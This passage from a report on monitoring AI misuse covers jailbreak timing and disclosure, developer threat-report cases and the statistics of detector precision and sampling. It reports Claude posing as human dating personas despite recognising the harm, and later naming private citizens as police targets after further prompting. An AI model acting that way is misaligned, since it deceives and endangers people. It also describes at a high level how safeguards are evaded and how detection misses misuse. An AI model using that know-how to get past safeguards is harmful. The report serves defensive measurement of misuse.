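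In automated search, software generates and tests candidate jailbreaks, so they may never appear on a forum. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The earliest sign of such a search may be repeated attempts from the same accounts, which only the developer can see.

### How much expert time a jailbreak takes

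AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, so it also measures how long its experts need to find one. It has published a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

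This is a real improvement, but two tests are weak evidence of a trend. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven-hour test required a new jailbreak. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing known weaknesses. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. However, once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the seven hours of work.

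Protection also varies within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of harm. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because fewer harmless requests resemble it. A developer that published only its best figure would make its protection against other harms look stronger than it is.

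More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes stronger protection mostly to the effort companies put into it. Models whose weights anyone can download are harder to protect, because users can switch off the monitoring and the developer can't fix copies it doesn't host.

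In 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The earlier seven-hour figure comes from a test of different harms, so the shorter time here doesn't show that safeguards weakened. Automated search will also complicate future comparisons, since it replaces some of the expert's time with computing.

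### Who notices a jailbreak first

A developer can learn of a new jailbreak from five main sources, which tend to pick it up at different stages.

| Source | What it reveals early | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums and websites | Reusable jailbreaks that amateurs are passing around | Private groups, and whether anyone uses the jailbreak for harm |
| Bug bounties | Techniques that skilled outsiders would rather sell than post | Harms and products that the programme doesn't cover |
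| Researchers' disclosures | New kinds of weakness, often with systematic tests | Anything that the researchers have no safe way to report |
| Invited testers | Weaknesses in a new model before many people use it | What real users will try, and how many of them |
| The developer's own traffic | The number of accounts, their languages and their purposes | Successful jailbreaks that no detector flags |

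Jailbreak forums are easy to monitor, but their data is hard to interpret. Piet and colleagues treat the net votes on JailbreakChat, upvotes minus downvotes, as a sign of a jailbreak's cumulative success. Users could change their votes at any time, but if they didn't return after a model update broke a jailbreak, it would keep its high rank. The change in votes over the past week would be more useful for monitoring than the total.

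Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws privately, which gives skilled people a reason not to publish what they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw promise in new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic because similar ones already help secure ordinary software.

Researchers who want to report a jailbreak outside such a programme may struggle to find anyone to tell. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Few of these companies can be developers of leading chat models, so these percentages may not describe the largest laboratories. A later version of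 the study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, also compares the policies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that people who find jailbreaks in leading models lack a safe and reliable way to report them, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Shen and colleagues sent their jailbreak findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only one, the research group LMSYS, had acknowledged them by the time the team submitted its paper.

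Invited testers can start work before a model is released. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, with rapid feedback to the company. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and kept testing it after release. It found two security flaws that it first judged useless to attackers, but then discovered that they were serious when combined with another kind of attack. A jailbreak that a developer has filed as minor could turn out to be serious in the same way, although these two flaws were not jailbreaks.

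Only the developer's own traffic shows how widely a technique is used. Anthropic's Clio, for example, grouped many accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. But a jailbreak that works may produce neither a refusal nor a flag, so a week with few of either could mean that nobody has a new jailbreak or that the detectors cannot recognise one that is in use.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

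A single report of a jailbreak led Anthropic to take a leading model offline in June 2026. On 12 June, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government banned foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic later confirmed that the ban stemmed from a finding by Amazon researchers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in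 one case, wrote code to exploit one.

Outside experts, government testers and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon finding was consistent with that result, since a jailbreak can work on a narrow set of requests without being universal. Anthropic also argued that the harm was small, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. That comparison is a reasonable test of severity, although it came from the company whose product was under suspicion. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new detector, which also flags harmless programming requests more often.

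Anthropic has since opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. This might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic had no shared way to judge how serious one narrow jailbreak was.

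### Alarms and prevention

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its requests triggered safeguards on all four, but its testers still obtained information from each that could help someone plan an attack, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

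Developers may detect misuse too late to prevent it. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended a tester's account only after the testing had ended. That case would still appear as a success in a count of suspensions. Developers should therefore also measure the time from the first flag to an effective block, and check what the user obtained in between.

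The tests don't show how often such attempts succeed. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the platforms. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT‑6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. Replaying old requests is an easy way to check an update, but a real attacker who was refused would try something else.

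### A record for each technique

Reports from all these sources are easier to combine if they follow a common form. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes one that covers the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For harmful outputs, it also includes how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. A developer can then keep one record for each technique and add to it whenever the technique turns up again.

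| Entry | What to write down | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | Date and source, with separate dates for forums, reports and the developer's own traffic | A private group may have used it for months |
| Number of accounts | Distinct accounts per week, with linked accounts counted together | Researchers and curious users are among them |
| Success by model version | Share of test requests answered, with and without the jailbreak | The model may answer some requests anyway |
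| Kind of harm | A separate success rate for each category | An average can hide one badly protected category |
| Language | Languages seen in use and languages tested | A fix may work only in the languages tested |
| What remained after a fix | Success of the original and of altered versions, and new false alarms | The exact old text may fail while close relatives work |

The JailbreakHub data show how such a record would have developed for the role-play group that started on Reddit on 8 January 2023. It would have begun with a single post and listed 39 accounts by October. The June test would have shown that known jailbreaks still worked about as well as in March. The November test would have shown that most had stopped working, but that altered copies often got through. A developer that closed the record as soon as the original jailbreak failed would have missed those copies.

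The record explains how to reproduce each jailbreak, so it would also help an attacker. GAO withheld its prompts and methods for that reason. A developer can similarly keep the text of each jailbreak in a restricted file and give other staff only the dates, counts and success rates.

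## Case reports of misuse that developers found and stopped

Developers learn little about what people do with a model's answers from knowing that a jailbreak works. The most detailed public evidence on that comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe harmful operations that they found on their own services and banned. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's latest report, published on 10 September 2026, covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas of harm: cyber attacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which is the covert harvesting of a model's answers to train a rival model.

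### Dating apps staffed by a chatbot

A Chinese app studio used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more.

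Few of the studio's requests would have looked wrong on their own. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the apps sent to the model, resembled that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the charging was visible within any exchange. This may slightly understate what its safeguards could have caught, since the prompt also contained an instruction that the personas never disclose that they were automated. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, but the model still replied in character.

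Anthropic does not say how it first discovered the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, so the conversations may have played little part in the discovery. Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used for pictures and suggested replies.

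The logs show the deception and its scale, but Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost. OpenAI had some evidence of earnings in a similar case, a fake dating service run from Cambodia that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write daily reports on their victims, and the reports suggested that the operation was handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify the figures, and workers may exaggerate their earnings to a supervisor. It had firmer evidence about another group, which posed as lawyers offering to recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI and one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about that scam, which confirms that it existed but not how much it earned.

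### An institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. The site ranked countries by "sovereignty" on an index that favoured Russia, and it listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the experts' articles and found 34 of them elsewhere online. A paper by three migration researchers had reappeared under the name of a professor of food science.

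The users mostly asked ChatGPT for social media posts promoting these articles and for replies to real people on the newsletter site Substack. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for most of the posts in English and told the model to remove any linguistic clues to their nationality. One user also generated German posts that criticised Ukraine and the German government. The articles and the index did not come from OpenAI's models, so the company's logs covered only the promotion.

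OpenAI followed the posts to the website, where it found more evidence of a Russian connection. An article about German politics mentioned the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called this governing coalition the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the text had probably been machine-translated.

OpenAI banned the accounts. It judged the immediate impact limited because typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI considers the institute more significant than its audience, because the operators could have expanded it later. This forecast is plausible, but no one has observed the harm it describes. OpenAI also couldn't determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a handful of people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute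 at conferences.

Both companies compare such cases using the Breakout Scale, which rates an influence operation from 1 to 6 by how far its content has spread. OpenAI put the Burke operation at the lower end of category 3, meaning it was active on several platforms and there was some sign of a real audience. The scale measures exposure and does not show whether anyone changed their mind.

The text a model writes is also a poor guide to how many people will see it. In another Russian operation, OpenAI traced seven posts generated from one prompt. Six appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. A developer looking only at its own logs would have seen seven similar sentences and could not have told which would be widely read.

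### A surveillance system that outlived the ban

One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, relied mainly on the model to engineer a national surveillance platform. Anthropic says the subscriber was building it for Mali's state intelligence service, to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can compile a dossier on any phone number. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

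Anthropic does not say how it found the account. It banned the consultant and built detectors for similar work, but acknowledges that this stopped only the design work. The finished platform doesn't need Claude because it runs local models on the customer's own computers.

The logs are good evidence of what the consultant built. Anthropic supports its account of the danger by citing the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. The potential harm is much greater than in the Burke case, but Anthropic hasn't shown how much of it has happened and doesn't identify anyone whom the service has tracked with this platform.

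Earlier, in June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building another surveillance tool, a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real people. The two cases look the same in a count of bans, so a developer should also record how far each project had got.

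### How investigators connect the accounts

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's detectors blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. Such research can serve vaccine development as well as weapons, so the text alone didn't show which purpose the work had. Anthropic looked further because the application presented the work as civilian but placed it at a military research institute.

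The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations, but the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts, where they discussed their customers and the trouble those customers had with refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no records.

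OpenAI likewise looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior", and the published cases show several kinds of evidence that can reveal them.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a request | The blocked grant application | Harmless work can use the same words |
| What users reveal about themselves | A scam worker asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer" | Careful users reveal less |
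| Shared infrastructure | Some 70 fake news sites ran on one deployment, which led to a single Claude account | Unrelated customers can share a reseller's network |
| Account and payment details | Nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards | Stolen access keys charge an honest customer |
| Activity elsewhere | Those news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes | It appears only after publication |
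| A tip from outside | Researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group pointed Anthropic to a radio propaganda operation | Someone else has to notice first |

The radio case shows why outside tips matter. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to write stories, scripts and rules for scoring staff, and a local station broadcast the results. Much of the output looked like ordinary local journalism. Anthropic could see the drafts, but listeners and outside researchers were better placed to notice what went on air.

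### Where one message is not enough

A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests individually mundane, but together they formed a plan to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses through companies in third countries, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described evading European trade controls. A detector that examined those briefings could have exposed the scheme, and an investigator could then have reviewed the ordinary requests with the scheme in mind.

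Looking at whole accounts helps, but an account doesn't always correspond to one person. The operator of a fake-news service in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so each account produced only part of the total. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers of one reseller shared a single account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Claude to write a grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Adding up everything in that account would have mixed this customer's work with other people's.

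Stolen access keys are a harder problem because the suspicious traffic appears under an honest customer's name. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties used a rotating set of stolen keys, and the requests blended in with the owners' own. Banning the accounts would have punished the victims. The developer instead needs to detect the change in behaviour within the account and let the owner replace the key.

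People can also switch between companies' models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found a hashtag from the report on several websites, in posts that almost nobody had viewed. OpenAI's monitoring would have recorded the first request as a successful refusal. Only the second request showed that the refusal hadn't stopped the campaign.

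Some people who misuse chat models try more than one. In February 2025, OpenAI described groups that had apparently used or tried both its own models and those of another American laboratory. More recently, Anthropic watched researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu give up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable 5 and turn to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Misuse of the newest model can therefore fall because users have moved to another one. To tell whether total misuse has fallen, a developer would have to look at its older models and exchange information with its competitors.

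Sometimes the model does only a small part of the work. The Burke operators used it for advertisements and the Chinese campaign for editing. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons also test-fired a rocket. Anthropic learned of the test because the group asked Claude within hours why it had apparently failed. If the test had succeeded, the logs might have contained no sign of it.

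### What a count of bans can mean

The number of accounts varies widely between cases. The Mali platform involved one account, and two Iranian surveillance units used 16. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude and save the answers for training. In a count of banned accounts, Moonshot's operation would have more than 5,000 times the weight of the Mali platform, although many people would consider the surveillance of a whole country more serious.

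Totals of banned accounts are also difficult to compare over time. Suppose that 1,000 accounts break a company's rules in the first half of a year and the company catches and bans 30% of them, or 300. In the second half it bans 450. Ignoring accounts banned by mistake, the rise could mean that more accounts broke the rules, that the company caught a larger share of them, or both.

| Situation | Accounts breaking the rules | Share caught | Accounts banned | Accounts missed |
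|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| More misuse | 1,500 | 30% | 450 | 1,050 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 550 |
| Wider rule | 1,500, of which 500 were acceptable before | 30% | 450 | 1,050 |

The same number of bans can result from better detection, which is good news, or from more misuse, which is bad news. A wider rule can also add bans without any change in users' behaviour. The company can separate these explanations by running the old detector alongside the new one for a while and by counting separately the bans for conduct that the old rule allowed. Outsiders can't do this from a published total.

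Anthropic has recently launched new detectors for explosives and weapons development, so a rise in bans for such work wouldn't necessarily mean that more people were attempting it. The recorded reason for a ban can also mislead. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, partly for state programmes. Anthropic's biological detectors mostly let the work through by design, because the same research can lead to medicines. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so a table of bans by reason might list them as location offences.

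The number of banned accounts can also rise when banned people open new ones. After Anthropic removed one pool of accounts that it links to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. This is one reason Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. A count of distinct operations, with the number that returned after a ban, would be more informative than a count of accounts.

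Successful appeals offer some check on mistaken bans, but dividing them by all bans would make the company's judgement look more accurate than it is for genuine customers. Someone who has registered thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal against each ban, whereas a recruiter who has lost the account they use for work will probably appeal. It would be better to calculate the rate for established paying accounts alone, and to have staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

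Reports to the authorities are also a poor measure of misuse, because companies decide which cases to pass on. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities "where appropriate", but its account of the September cases gives no total.

### How far to trust the reports

Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It gives no total to compare them with, such as the number of accounts it examined or the volume of traffic in the same months. The nine influence operations therefore do not show that such operations are common, or that they have become more common since an earlier report that described one.

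Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served harmful purposes. The search is more useful than five striking examples for judging how common such work is, because it includes the uninteresting results. But it covers only one group of users, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts worried it.

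Case reports leave out operations that nobody detected, so the number of those operations has to be estimated statistically; more case studies can't settle it. The reports probably also overrepresent careless people. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malicious aims are often unsophisticated, because a skilled user can make each request look beneficial. Several Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their identities but then named their employers in their conversations with Claude. More disciplined groups may be absent from the reports because they didn't make such mistakes.

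Anthropic draws broad conclusions from this selection, including that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its evidence includes a striking case in which thieves copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But Anthropic has no comparison with similar thieves who lacked AI, so the case doesn't show how much of the speed came from the model.

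Outsiders can't inspect the conversations. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic publishes claims "that cannot be verified". The user isn't an expert, but the complaint is fair for any claim based on private logs. Journalists have to take such findings on trust too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) presents the scale of the Chinese programme as OpenAI's interpretation of its evidence. OpenAI's claim that hundreds of staff were involved relied heavily on one user's status reports, and the company could find only some of the described activity online.

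The companies also have a commercial interest in publishing some of these findings, though the findings may well be correct. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. In its report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models and says that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 drove one of them away. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, that campaigned against new data centres in the United States, which OpenAI needs for its business.

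Other details are easier to believe because a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would have left them out. Anthropic admits that Claude at first refused to write a report for Chinese police on suppressing dissent but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In a related case, the model helped across many sessions without any intervention.

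Outsiders can check what happens away from the chat service, because social media posts, website registrations and copied articles are often public. OpenAI links to many of them. Anthropic's findings about the platform for profiling social media users matched a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which had described the same vendor's product from a leaked brochure. Such matches support the companies' account of who was involved, but they can't confirm what someone asked a model to do.

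Despite these weaknesses, only the developer sees the requests, and it may see them before an operation has an audience. Its reports can help other companies look for the same pattern. In 2026, for example, OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to ChatGPT after being removed. Anthropic searched its own service and found an account producing political posts for Kenya in batches of 50, written to look like the opinions of ordinary citizens. A lead from Meta had also helped OpenAI find a user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles for African news sites under the name of a scholar who doesn't seem to exist.

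Some of this exchange has to stay private. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published web addresses and the apps' names so that others could recognise them. It privately told Apple and Google how the apps had hidden features from their reviewers, because they could act on the information and other scammers could have copied the method.

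## What statistics allows a monitor to detect

A developer needs rates and samples to estimate how much misuse its investigators missed, or to tell whether a rise in alerts means a rise in misuse. The arithmetic is simple, but harmful conversations are so rare that intuition about the results is unreliable.

### Why most alerts are false

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Suppose that N conversations arrive in a day and that the prevalence is π. Then Nπ conversations are harmful, and the detector flags Nπ · TPR of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it wrongly flags N(1 − π) · FPR of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

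precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.1%. That FPR is a tenth of the one at which Piet and colleagues compared detectors. Each day, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Only 8.7% of its alerts are correct, so reviewers dismiss ten or eleven for each one they confirm.

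| Situation | Harmful conversations | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 | 8.7% |
| Misuse doubles | 2,000 | 1,900 | 9,998 | 11,898 | 16.0% |
| New harmless users double the FPR | 1,000 | 950 | 19,998 | 20,948 | 4.5% |

Alerts rise by about 9% when misuse doubles, but by about 91% when harmless newcomers, such as the recruiters with their candidates' résumés, double the FPR. The raw alert count therefore depends mostly on harmless traffic, and a developer who used it to measure misuse would worry more about the newcomers than about a doubling of misuse.

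Reviewing a random sample of the alerts solves this problem. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers would confirm about 87 at the starting point, 160 after misuse doubles and 45 after the FPR doubles. Multiplying the confirmed share by the day's total alerts gives roughly 950, 1,900 and 950 true alerts, respectively. The margin of error at the starting point is about ±190, so a doubling of misuse would be detectable within a day.

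Lowering the FPR would help the reviewers far more than raising the TPR. A detector that caught every harmful conversation would raise precision from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while one with a tenth of the FPR would raise it to 49%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same priority at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts every day. Pinterest writes the model's instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while still catching enough of the real violations.

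### Correcting the flagged share

If a developer knows both error rates, it can estimate the prevalence without reviewing any alerts. The flagged share of traffic is π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR, and solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses this formula to correct the errors of an automatic judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 article on medical screening.

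On the invented service, the flagged share is 0.10949%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 94.9% gives 0.01%, the correct prevalence. But if the developer overestimates the FPR as 0.11%, the formula gives about −54 harmful conversations a day. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to study peer reviews, replaces such negative estimates with zero. If the developer did the same here, they would report no misuse on a day with 1,000 harmful conversations.

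To measure the FPR to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 384,000 harmless conversations, and the uncertainty would still be as large as the prevalence. A developer that could label that many would do better to count the harmful conversations in a random sample of the same size. It would expect to find about 38, enough to estimate the prevalence to within about a third.

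The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same when the traffic changes. They can change by far more than a hundredth of a percentage point. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector whose threshold was set for an FPR of 5% but gave 12% to 27% on real users' prompts. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the FPR exceeds about a tenth of the flagged share. On the invented service the FPR is 91% of the flagged share, so the correction is badly needed, but it is too sensitive to changes in the error rates to be reliable.

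A low TPR causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a customer-transaction system. It concludes that when such a judge flags almost nothing, we cannot infer how common failures are. If a detector misses a new jailbreak completely, the corrected estimate will be the same whether ten people use it or ten thousand.

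### Sampling the conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations cannot work out the TPR, however many they read. With the 950 true alerts, the TPR is 95% if the detector missed 50 conversations and 50% if it missed 950. The alerts would be the same in both cases, so reviewers also have to read conversations that the detector did not flag.

The simplest method is to draw unflagged conversations at random. If the TPR is 95%, about 1 unflagged conversation in 200,000 is harmful, and a sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of containing any. A sample with no harmful conversations still puts an upper limit on the harmful share. If that share is p, the chance of finding none in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So when a random sample of n contains no cases, the rate is below about 3/n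 with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes a sample of about 300,000 conversations with no harmful ones.

| Unflagged conversations read, none harmful | Upper limit on the harmful share | Most that the detector misses per day | Lowest plausible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 3,000 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 300 | 76% |
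| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 90% |

If the monitor misses 50 conversations a day, the largest sample has a 78% chance of containing at least one of them. Finding one raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n and reduces the lowest plausible TPR to 86%. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies the rule to a mental health chat service. Clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000, without knowing what the automatic systems had decided. They looked for users who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-injury and received no crisis information. For a sample of 600, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.5%, or 100 such failures in the 20,000 conversations. This is weak reassurance for such a severe harm, though better than a claim based on flagged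 conversations alone.

OpenAI uses a stricter version of the rule of three to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) require at least ten occurrences, because an automatic audit might miss a single one. They also allow for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour at once. With about 700,000 sampled items, their limit is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but only for an audit that never misses anything. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a new misbehaviour just under their limit could occur about 286 times a day.

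Reviewers who read a random sample spend most of their time on harmless conversations, such as those about recipes and homework. A score-weighted sample instead favours conversations with high detector scores. Suppose that 40 of the 50 missed conversations are among the 100,000 that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers who read a random tenth of those 100,000 would find about four. Each conversation had a 1 in 10 chance of being selected, so each missed one they find counts as ten, and four of them give an estimate of 40. In general, the developer counts each case as one divided by its chance of selection, which removes the bias from sampling high-scoring conversations more often. The other ten missed conversations are scattered among 9.9 million with lower scores, and finding them still takes a large random sample.

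Dobi and colleagues use this method at Pinterest to estimate the share of views that go to posts that violate its rules. A post's chance of selection grows with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every post's chance above zero. Across three policy areas, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

They also simulated what happens when the risk score gets worse at recognising violations, as it might with an unfamiliar jailbreak. The estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error grew by up to 63%. Relying more heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because an occasional low-scoring violation then counted for a very large number of others.

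Pinterest can sample daily because a language model does most of the labelling, but some of the model's labels may be false positives. On the invented service, one or two of 300,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, but a labelling model with an FPR of 0.1% would wrongly mark about 300 as harmful. People would have to check every positive label before using the total.

Sample size also determines how small a change the developer can notice. Dobi and colleagues compare averages over two separate weeks. The smallest relative change they would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about 0.76 · h/π, where h is the margin of error of a single day's estimate and π is the prevalence. With 100,000 random conversations a day and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the smallest detectable change is 47%. The developer would probably notice a doubling of misuse but miss a 25% rise.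 Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. The researchers call the formula a best case because real errors carry over from one day to the next.

### Noticing a change without labels

Labelling takes time, so a monitor also needs tests that work on unlabelled requests. One option is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, an approach that *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) examines. The developer mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, accuracy will be close to the 50% expected from guessing. Higher accuracy means that the two sets differ, and the developer can look for the change in the requests that the classifier rates most likely to be new.

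The held-out part can't be used for training, which makes the test less suitable for small samples. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that the test loses power because it only counts right and wrong answers.

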